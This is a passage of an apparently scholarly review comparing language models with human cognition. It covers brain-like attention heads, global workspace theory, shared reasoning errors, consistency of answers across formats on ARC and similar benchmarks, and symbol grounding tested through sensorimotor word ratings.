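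The team then removed heads step by step, starting with those that ranked highest on each measure, and compared the damage with that caused by removing the same number of heads at random. The figures are averages over the 17 models.

| Heads removed first | Greatest loss of accuracy beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
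| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Heads most like the EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 attention heads with the highest causal scores, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones.

The function-vector heads came first in this table, as expected, because the team selected them for their effect on the answer. The comparison with random heads is a better test of whether brain-like heads matter, and it shows that they do, slightly. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, removing brain-like heads hurt performance more than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models.

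Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. Repetition heads attended mostly to the repeated symbols, and novelty heads to the odd one out, such as the single B in AAABAAA. Removing repetition heads did moderate harm, up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. But after the team removed 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B, a simple classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the output of later concept heads. Removing novelty heads never did more than 0.3 points more harm than removing random heads, and for most of the test it did less.

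Novelty heads also matched human gaze most closely. Their attention correlated with where people looked in all 17 models (0.37 on average), while the attention of repetition heads correlated negatively. So the heads whose attention is most like people's contribute least to solving the problem. The design of the task may be part of the reason. In five of the eight patterns, the odd one out is also the correct answer, and the match with human gaze was much stronger for those five (0.47) than for the other three (0.12). People may look at that symbol because it is rare or because they have worked out that it comes next. A model's head could attend to the same symbol without passing on anything the model uses.

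These results are good evidence against treating a match with brain activity as a sign of shared computation, but much weaker evidence that people solve the task differently from models. The EEG data are averaged over participants, allow only 28 comparisons, and were recorded while people inspected the icons at their own pace, so they may reflect looking and attention more than reasoning. If they contain little information about how people reason, comparing them with a model can't show whether any of its components match human reasoning. Other recordings might match different attention heads.

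These results also do not contradict Merlin and Toneva, who found that models became worse at language tasks when they were trained to predict brain activity poorly. That training changed whole representations, and a representation can be useful even if no single brain-like attention head matters much.

### The global workspace

Single attention heads may be too small a unit for comparing a model with a brain. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace. In this theory, many specialised processes, such as those for faces, words or movements, run at the same time, and most of their results are not shared with other processes. A few results at a time enter the workspace, which makes them available to all the other processes. The person can then talk about them, remember them and plan with them.

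Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed a version of the workspace theory based on long-range connections between brain regions, especially frontal and parietal ones. When a word appears too briefly for people to report it, the brain activity it causes soon dies away. When they can report it, activity often surges suddenly, spreads across much of the brain and lasts. The semantic hub is meant to explain how the brain forms the concept of a dog, while the workspace is meant to explain how the thought of a dog comes to guide what a person says and does next.

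Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compare this workspace with a language model's verbalizable representations, which are internal states the model can put into words. The comparison is about how information circulates, so it could hold even if no attention head resembles anything in the brain.

A model's ability to report a state is weak evidence of a workspace by itself, because a language model is trained entirely to produce words. The model should also use the same state for other purposes, so that changing it alters both what the model reports and how it solves a problem. Wide availability is also weak evidence in a transformer, because each layer passes on everything it received. The evidence would be stronger if such states held only a little information at a time, while much of the processing happened outside them. Neuroscientists treat this limited capacity as central to the theory, and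 nothing in a transformer's design obviously imposes it.

### Mistakes that people and models share

People reason differently depending on what a problem is about, even when its logic stays the same. The best-known example is the Wason task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many succeed when it is about something familiar, such as who may drink alcohol. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported the same advantage for realistic rules in several language models, including GPT-3.5.

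Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the cause of such effects inside the models. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. One scenario reads "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", and the choices are "warmer" and "colder". They count "colder" as correct because the soup isn't on the stove.

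People were right 71 per cent of the time, and small changes made a large difference. With coffee on the table, 79 per cent of answers were correct, compared with fewer than 1 per cent with stew. People also did a little better when someone turned around while standing north of a city than while standing north of a painting, although turning around doesn't change where north is in either case.

The models tended to fail where people did. The accuracy of Gemma-4-12B, the model that best matched the human data, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 combinations of scenario and question format. Within a single combination the match was only moderate, but it remained after Studdiford and Lupyan allowed for how common the word sequences were. In a second group of 70 people, those who had got a question wrong were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong when it came up again, so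 the human mistakes weren't just lapses of attention.

Some of these mistakes may be sensible readings of a strange text. A person who reads that Ali turned on the stove probably assumes that the stove matters, and people heat stew. Models trained on human writing would pick up the same assumption. The agreement between people and models would then be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how they reason about heat, because it would partly reflect how they interpret a story.

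To find out what drives the agreement, Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the models' attention heads by which kind of change affects them more. They made three changes to each scenario that should alter the answer, such as changing north to south, and three that should not, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They then copied one head's activity from the changed scenario into the original and measured how far the model's answer moved. Abstraction-sensitive heads have more effect when the relation changes, while content-sensitive heads have more effect when only the objects change.

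The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads, so they do represent the abstract relations. But across the 15 models the team examined in this way, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads, which reduced it even less than removing heads at random. The activity of content-sensitive heads also predicted human accuracy better. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

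The conclusion about models has good support, but some of the lost likeness to people could come from general damage caused by removing the content-sensitive heads. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, and removing them also made the models less accurate. A model that no longer distinguishes a scenario about stew from one about coffee will probably make many kinds of errors.

The conclusion about people is more speculative, because nobody removed anything from a human brain. People and models may make similar mistakes because they use similar mechanisms, but people could also have an abstract understanding that they often fail to apply. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent such relations abstractly. Someone who says that the painting is now south can think again and see the error.

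The more accurate models also matched human answers less well, because they avoided common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent. This counts against a simple version of the Platonic idea, in which improvement always brings models closer to the brain. The same DeepSeek model had matched human solution times well, so a model can resemble people in how much effort a problem takes without making the same errors.

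### Handling a pattern without its content

Other work has found abstract mechanisms that do drive a model's answers. Vankov and colleagues mention the debate over whether models use symbols, and cite *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) by Yukang Yang and colleagues. Yang's team studied simple rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. They traced the answer through three groups of attention heads at increasing depth:

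- Symbol abstraction heads turn each word into a variable according to its relations with the other words, so that the first and third words of an example both become A.
- Symbolic induction heads work out from the earlier examples which variable should come next.
- Retrieval heads find the word that the variable stands for in the current example and output it.

The sequences "cup tree cup" and "lamp sock lamp" both follow the pattern ABA. A model given these and then "fish door" would predict A, then look up the word that A stands for, "fish". The prediction step uses the pattern, not the particular words. Theorists of symbolic thought have long said that reasoning requires something close to this, although nobody built it into the model.

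The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ so much. When a sequence is made of arbitrary words, their content doesn't help, so a model can succeed only by following the pattern. Content is usually very helpful in a story about soup and a stove, but it misleads in many of the scenarios that Studdiford and Lupyan wrote. A model could have mechanisms for both following patterns and using content, and rely on whichever worked best for similar text in training.

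People also handle arbitrary patterns. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants who had listened to syllables in an ABA pattern could tell it from ABB, even with new syllables. We don't know whether infants do this with anything like the three steps in the model. To find out, researchers would need recordings that can separate a variable from the syllable that fills it, and the frontal EEG average used for the AAABAAA task is probably too coarse for that.

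## Does a model's reasoning survive a change of format?

A model that can complete an ABA pattern with any words is, to that extent, reasoning independently of the particular words. Researchers can test whether this independence extends to format by comparing the model's answers, without access to its hidden states. If a model reasons with concepts that aren't tied to any format, it should give the same answer whether a problem is presented as text, a picture, speech or code, and in any language it knows well.

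Researchers measure this in two ways. They compare accuracy between formats, or they calculate consistency:

consistency = questions with the same answer in every format / all questions

A model can be equally accurate in two formats and still answer many questions differently. For example, it might get 80 of 100 questions right as text and 80 right as pictures. If the 20 it misses as pictures are all different from the 20 it misses as text, its answers change on 40 questions.

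Many models also answer with some randomness, so their inconsistency between formats should be compared with their inconsistency within a single format. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the same 48 puzzles three times in the same format. It was right every time or wrong every time on only 81 per cent of them. Some of the inconsistency between formats may therefore be due to randomness.

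### One puzzle in colours and in digits

Language models usually receive ARC's grid puzzles as digits. In the basic prompt from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the model learns only that each cell is a whole number from 0 to 9 that represents a colour. Here is an invented puzzle, in which 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 7 orange and 8 cyan:

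```
Example, before    Example, after    Test, before
0 2 2 0 0          0 0 0 0 0         0 7 7 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
0 0 8 8 0          0 0 8 8 0         0 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0         4 4 0 0 0
```

In the coloured version, a person sees a red bar, a cyan bar and a green bar, one above another, and then only the cyan one. The obvious rule is to keep the middle bar, so the answer to the test is its middle bar, the blue one, alone. A model that reads the digits row by row has to work out first that there are bars. But the digits give it the bars' exact positions, which it would have to estimate from a picture.

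The digits also add a numerical order that the picture lacks. Because 8 is greater than 2 and 3, "keep the highest number" explains the example just as well, but in the test that rule would wrongly keep the orange bar. Real puzzles have more examples, which rule out many but not all of these coincidences.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are simpler than ARC's and cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They gave each puzzle to three reasoning models as digits and as a picture, with and without the ability to run Python programs. The table shows the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

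| Model | Digits | Picture | Digits, with Python | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73 per cent right at the first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91 per cent for the same study of people, probably because that figure includes puzzles solved on later attempts.

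The models also had to state the rule they found, and the researchers checked whether it matched the one the puzzle's designers intended. With digits and Python, about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended rule or one that didn't fit the examples. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people, although the researchers could not classify a fifth of the people's rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, then by their colour's number, and removed the first two.

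When given pictures, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40 per cent against 29 per cent for o3, and 24 per cent against 6 per cent for Gemini). The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. They also had to answer in digits, whereas people drew their answers with an editing tool.

Comparing the rules the models found, instead of their grids, therefore better shows how much reasoning survives the change. Calculated from the published percentages, o3's rate of finding the intended rule was about 57 per cent with digits and fell 17 points with pictures, whereas its score on grids fell 46 points. Claude's rate of finding the rule still fell about 43 points.

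The team also tested GPT-5.2 after replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which does not change the puzzles themselves. Its average accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and from 23 to 15 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Part of the model's skill therefore depended on the notation, and poor visual perception cannot explain the drop. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model became too used to the standard digits in training. The symbols may also be harder to process because they have other uses in text and may split into tokens less evenly.

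### Using one rule in several ways

Even within one format, a correct answer can overstate how well a model has grasped a rule. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can also define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and apply the rule in reverse. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, produced the correct grid for 84 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but passed all five further tests for only 47 per cent. Some drop is expected when a model must pass five more tests, but the figure would have been 34 per cent if the five results had been unrelated, so they must partly reflect a common grasp of the rule.

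Applying a rule repeatedly is also difficult. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, all in digits. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. But every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model that had found the right rule and could apply it reliably would usually solve all ten.

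The models' internal states grouped the puzzles mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules differed considerably, and less by the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. The models seem to form abstractions that hold across puzzles, but not always the ones a person would choose.

### Chess, chemistry and sheet music

*IsoBench* (2024) was an early attempt to test models on exactly the same content in different formats. One of its tasks is to decide whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither. Claude 3 was right 43 per cent of the time from a graph, 74 per cent from a formula and 78 per cent from computer code, where guessing would give 33 per cent. But another model judged whether a curve was convex or concave more accurately from the graph (75 per cent) than from the formula (66 per cent).

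Some later tests used a picture of the written question, which mostly checks whether a model can read. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four fields that have separate notations for text and pictures: chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. A chess position, for example, can be a string of letters and numbers or a drawing of the board. On 3,200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 80.4 per cent with text and 63.2 per cent with pictures. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82.7 and 57.8 per cent.

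GPT-5 gave the same answer in both formats 62.7 per cent of the time. Suppose that its successes in the two formats were unrelated and its mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options. It would then have agreed with itself about 53 per cent of the time:

0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368) / 3 ≈ 0.53

With those two accuracies, agreement could be at most about 83 per cent. The actual agreement is much closer to what unrelated answers would produce, and some of it would arise anyway because certain questions are easy in any format. If GPT-5 solves a problem as text, that is therefore weak evidence that it can solve the same problem as a picture.

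Tang and colleagues trace many errors to how models read the input. Models split the text notations into awkward tokens, and they see things in pictures that are not there. GPT-5 did best with both formats together, at 85.7 per cent, so each format seems to have given the model something it missed in the other. But Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse with both than with text alone, and *Compose and Fuse* (2025) finds that adding an equivalent picture to a text helps little or not at all.

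The gap also appears when models learn a task from examples. In *TwinICL* (2026), all six models did better with text than with pictures, by 12 to 29 percentage points after 16 examples. On some same-or-different tasks, the gap was small because the models were close to guessing in both formats.

### When the model has read the picture correctly

A model can get a question in a picture wrong by misreading it, or by reading it correctly and then reasoning badly. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models questions as typed text, as a picture of that text and as a mixture of the two. To separate these failures, they counted only questions whose text the model could copy out without a mistake. They also set the models' randomness to zero.

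Consistency ranged from 6.6 per cent for the weakest model to 90.7 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The very low scores partly reflect low ability, since a model that is guessing will rarely give the same answer three times. But the colour and resolution of the text also affected answers, even when the model had read every letter correctly. The hidden states of more consistent models also distinguished more clearly between matching and non-matching pairs of text and picture. We would expect this if models represent text and pictures in a shared space, although more capable models may simply do better on both measures.

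*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) uses a similar control, in which the model copies the text from the picture and then solves the problem from its own copy. In an invented example, a model gets 90 per cent right from the original text, 87 per cent from its copy and 75 per cent directly from the picture. Reading errors account for 3 of the 15 points lost, and the other 12 come from reasoning directly from the picture. The models in the study did consistently worse with pictures, although they could extract the text and solve the problems in written form.

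*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that its seven models were much less likely to work through a problem step by step when it came as a picture, and their errors then built up. If this is the main cause of the gap between text and pictures, the gap comes more from habit than from a lack of shared concepts. This would also explain why a model might do better after copying out the text, since that returns the problem to the format in which the model usually reasons.

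### Speech and other languages

Models also tend to do worse with speech than with text. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), voice models scored 40.4 percentage points below text models on average, and the gap was wider for problems with several steps. But the comparison includes pairs of different models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-realtime, and voice models have to start replying almost immediately. The figure is therefore a fair comparison of the products, but it doesn't reliably measure how much speech itself affects the scores.

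*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), by contrast, compared both formats within one model. It trained the speech model Moshi to work through school mathematics problems in either text or speech. In this comparison, the format mainly affected how many tokens the model used. Accuracy was similar, but the spoken working took 369 tokens on average and the written working took 119.

Some tests of spoken reasoning hardly depend on the speech. In *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), a model got 57.9 per cent of 1,000 questions right when it received each one both aloud and in writing. Replacing the recording with other audio lowered its score only to about 55 per cent, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.7 per cent.

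Models are inconsistent even when only the language of a question changes, which problems with seeing or hearing cannot explain. *When Language Shapes Thought* reported that GPT and Gemini models did better on questions in the original language than on English translations of them. Qian and Scherrer could often correct Gemma-3-4B's answer by copying one hidden state from a successful run in another language. The model could evidently answer correctly in the weaker language once it had the right hidden state, but it often failed to reach that state by itself. This resembles the cases where a model can read a picture but not reason from it.

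### Two circuits for one task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the cause of the gap inside three models that take pictures and text. They wrote five tasks in two versions each, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they identified a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward units that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. To test a circuit, they replaced all activity outside it with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. They accepted the smallest circuit that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance.

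The team then compared the circuits for pictures and text at three places in the prompt. They measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, corrected for chance. They also swapped corresponding parts between the two circuits to see whether each would still work.

| Place in the prompt | Average overlap | Result of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
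| The picture or list | about 0% | no better than random parts |
| The question | 12% | little loss |
| The last token, where the answer begins | 38% | little loss |

The low overlap for the question is surprising because its words are the same in both versions. Yet the components are interchangeable, so the models seem to have two sets that do much the same job. This fits poorly with a hub in which all the senses use the same units. It fits better with shared reasoning, because two sets of components can carry out the same steps.

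The main difference is in how the models process the picture itself. The picture's hidden states become more like those of the matching text from layer to layer, but mostly too late, after the relevant information has already passed from the picture to the tokens of the question.

To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues ran each model once, saved the picture's hidden states from a later layer, and ran the model again with those states inserted at an earlier layer. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. Reinserting the states gives a transformer a crude version of the brain's feedback, which a single pass through the layers lacks.

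The same treatment usually helped less with text, which suggests that extra processing alone does not fully explain the gains. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for one model on facts about a pictured person or landmark to 17.8 for another on the mood of a scene. The team used the best pair of layers in each case, which may overstate the results. Late alignment seems to cause part of the gap but leaves about two-thirds of it unexplained.

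### Which gaps have closed?

Newer models no longer show some of these differences. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model receives the same content in the second format instead of the first.

| Source | Model | Change of format | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IsoBench* | Claude 3 | formula to graph | −30.5 |
| Beger and colleagues | o3, without Python | digits to picture | −71.5 |
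| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5 | text notation to picture | −17.2 |
| van Sprang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | typed question to picture of it | −1.5 |
| Beger and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | digits to other symbols | −13.9 |

The table does not show a trend, because the content differs from row to row, but it suggests that by 2025 the best models had almost closed the gap for pictures of ordinary text, at least on general-knowledge questions.

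Some models now do at least as well with a scientific figure as with a written description of it, while others do worse. *ChemArgus* (2026) gives models chemistry problems in both formats. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two others did 6.5 to 7.7 points worse with the figure, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and MiniMax M3 did up to 2 points better. Claude Opus 5 did 7.7 points worse with figures on whole problems, but 3.2 points better with them when completing single steps. It can evidently use the figure, but something goes wrong over a long chain of reasoning. The descriptions may also make the problems easier, because a chemist has already decided what in the figure is worth mentioning.

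Scores on the ARC puzzles have risen much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive games, all of which people can solve. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

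These scores show that language models can solve such problems, but they don't show that the models would do as well in another format. Presentation still seems to matter in ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) tested nine ways of describing the opening screens of two games to a model. The model scored 3 out of 28 for understanding the scene when given a plain list of coordinates, and 25 when given a much shorter summary. The summary probably contained some interpretation already, so the two descriptions didn't have exactly the same content.

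### People prefer some formats too

Few people could multiply XLVII by XXIII without first converting them to 47 and 23. Smaller changes of format affect people less. In Hu and colleagues' data, people did arithmetic almost equally well in digits and in words, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 6 points lower with words. In Sirri and colleagues' experiment, adults were only slightly slower with sounds than with words.

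No one knows how well people would do on ConceptARC puzzles presented as rows of digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same numerical shortcuts. Comparing o3's 77 per cent on digits with people's 73 per cent on pictures is therefore misleading, because o3 and people each had the format that suited them. On pictures, the only format both have tried, people did far better than these models.

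People can also often convert a problem into a format that suits them. Tang and colleagues give the example of a chemist who receives a molecule as a string of letters and sketches its structure. Models can do something similar. When o3 used Python to analyse the pictures, its accuracy rose from 6 to 29 per cent. It is therefore too strict to expect people or models to give the same answer in every format before they have converted the problem. A fairer test would be to let them rewrite it however they liked, and then count how often the original format still changed the answer.

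## What do concepts learned from text lack without the senses?

Converting a problem into text works only if text can hold everything the problem requires. Text can do this for a sum or a chess position, but perhaps not for a flower. Someone who grows roses has watched them open, smelled them and pricked a finger on the thorns. A model trained only on text can learn whatever such people wrote about roses, but its concept of a rose could still lack anything they found too obvious or too difficult to put into words.

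### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In a 1990 paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the question of how words get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more definitions, so the learner never finds out what any word means. Harnad concluded that people must learn some words by recognising and dealing with the things themselves, and can then learn others from definitions built on those words. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told it looks like a horse with stripes.

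In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad argues that language models lack direct grounding, which comes through the senses and action. He thinks indirect grounding, which comes through words, depends on it. A model might converse so well that nobody could tell it from a person and still fail the test Harnad prefers, which requires a robot that can also deal with the things it talks about as well as a person can.

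Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, argue that a model can produce the statement that apples are red, but it represents "red" only by its position among words such as "sunrise", "wine" and "communist". They favour theories in which the brain represents an apple partly by reactivating the experience of seeing and tasting one, though they report that most researchers now also accept some representations not tied to any sense.

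This argument is about what a model's words are connected to and doesn't predict any particular mistake. A system with no grounding could in principle answer every question about roses as a gardener would. To find out whether models lack anything in practice, researchers have compared what models and people report about the same words.

### How people and models rate a flower

The largest comparison of this kind is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025). It focuses on the 4,442 English words shared by two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The ratings cover 18 dimensions. Seven are non-sensorimotor, meaning not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Six are sensory: sight, hearing, touch, taste,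 smell and interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body. Five are motor, and measure how much a person experiences the thing through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.

Four models rated the same words four times each, with almost the same instructions. The first prompts produced objections that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it. This makes the test easier, because a model only has to report what people experience, which people write about.

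The table shows how many dimensions each model passed. A model passed a dimension if its agreement with individual people was not detectably lower than their agreement with one another.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

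Analysing each dimension separately can miss how the dimensions combine, so Xu and colleagues also calculated how far apart each pair of words was on all the dimensions in a group, and compared these distances between models and people. They summarise the result as a decline in agreement from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor dimensions, but the pattern differed between the two families of models. For the GPT models, agreement was only slightly lower on the sensory dimensions than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and nearly all of the decline came with the motor dimensions. For the Google models, the decline came with the sensory dimensions, and agreement was about equally poor on the motor ones.

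Part of the motor gap may arise because people disagree with one another about actions. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected ratings of 112 ambiguous words in 448 sentences. On average, one person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for the senses, but only at about 0.47 for actions. No model can match people closely on questions they disagree about. The table allows for this because it uses people's agreement with one another as the standard, but the comparison of distances may not allow for it. Trott and Bergen also point out that a word on its own may bring different things to mind. For example, "table" can mean a piece of furniture or a grid of data.

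Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining motor gap. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The first seems likely to explain some of the gap, since hardly anyone writes that they bent at the waist to smell a flower when every reader knows how to do it.

### What did the pictures add?

GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5, and Gemini closer than PaLM, and in each pair only the better model had learned from images. To test whether the images were responsible, Xu and colleagues checked whether the models had improved most on the dimensions most closely related to vision in people's ratings. How closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the two GPT models and 26 per cent between the two Google models. The later models also improved on touch, perhaps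 because people can usually see the things they can touch.

But the models in each pair differ in many other ways, and their developers have not published the details. Low starting scores may also explain some of the gains. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5's correlation with people was only 0.27 for vision and 0.26 for how easy a thing is to imagine. In GPT-4, these rose to 0.76 and 0.91. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so a model can get such scores without training on images.

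Adding another sense doesn't guarantee a closer match to people. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, although OpenAI built GPT-4o to handle sound as well as images. Both models' ratings still differed more from people's ratings than people's ratings differed from one another.

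Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, accept that images enrich a model's concepts and ask which other senses would too. Vision may be so dominant in people that smell and taste add little to most concepts, in which case a model without those two senses would miss less than one might think. They suggest building separate models of sight, sound and language and testing which combination best predicts human behaviour. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains, because if it contains a lot, a text-only model isn't a clean example of a system without sensory information.

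### Colours and tones described in words

There is good evidence that language contains a lot of information about the senses. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours, musical notes, tastes and other sensations are. The models received only written descriptions, such as the code #FF0000 for a red, and three examples of human ratings. The researchers correlated the models' answers with the judgements of people who had experienced the sensations.

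| Sensation | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

For pitch and consonants, GPT-4 predicted human judgements about as well as one half of the human participants would predict the other half. The team had this human standard only for those two. When the researchers mapped GPT-4's colour judgements, placing similar colours close together, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel. Its use of colour words also depended on the language. In Russian, it separated *siniy* (blue) from *goluboy* (light blue) much as Russian speakers do.

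Some of these successes require little knowledge of sensation. The eight tones in the loudness test ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and a model could judge them well just by comparing numbers. Comparing numbers wouldn't work for pitch, because people hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, though many other notes are closer in frequency. The models' judgements reproduced this pattern. But books on music discuss octaves at length, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked it to explain its answers. A person deaf from birth could learn from such books which notes sound alike without being able to recognise any of them. The result is therefore strong evidence that text carries the structure of these sensations, but it doesn't show whether a model could pick out an octave by ear.

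Marjieh and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about the effect of training on images. GPT-4's advantage over the older models was about as large for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour, which is hard to explain by training on images. Marjieh and colleagues think richer training on text is the more likely cause. The two studies used different tasks, so both could be right, but the effect of images on GPT-4 remains quite uncertain.

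Models also arrive at fairly human dimensions when nobody specifies them. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave sets of three objects to a language model and to a model that takes images, and asked each which object was the odd one out. From millions of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions for each model. People could easily interpret many of these dimensions, such as whether something is an animal or food. This shows that both models sort everyday objects along lines that people recognise, but it is weaker evidence about smell or the feel of a petal, because a model can usually find the odd one out by knowing what kind of thing each object is.

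### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

A model that rates words poorly on sensory dimensions may still have the knowledge to rate them well. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training the finished model further) with people's ratings of 2,358 words on the same eleven sensory and motor dimensions. They then measured how closely the model's distances between 1,572 other words matched those in the human ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

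The model had never received ratings for the test words, and ratings for other words could hardly have taught it that people experience a shouter through hearing and the mouth. It must already have encoded what shouting involves. Ratings of Dutch words also raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for movement rose too, from 0.11 to 0.35.

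Wu, Conde and colleagues believe that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations to be more like those of a person with a body. But they examined only its ratings, and a simpler explanation is that it learned to express information it already had as ratings. Training on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved the ratings, as one would expect if the model mostly learned the particular task. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for vision were slightly negatively correlated with people's, although GPT-4o-mini can take images. That looks more like a failure to interpret the question correctly than a lack of information about what people can see. Taste improved less than most dimensions, from 0.36 to 0.56. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so the human ratings provided little to learn from.

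Newer models do fairly well without such training. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ratings of 751 nouns. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's over 14 dimensions, compared with about 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better.

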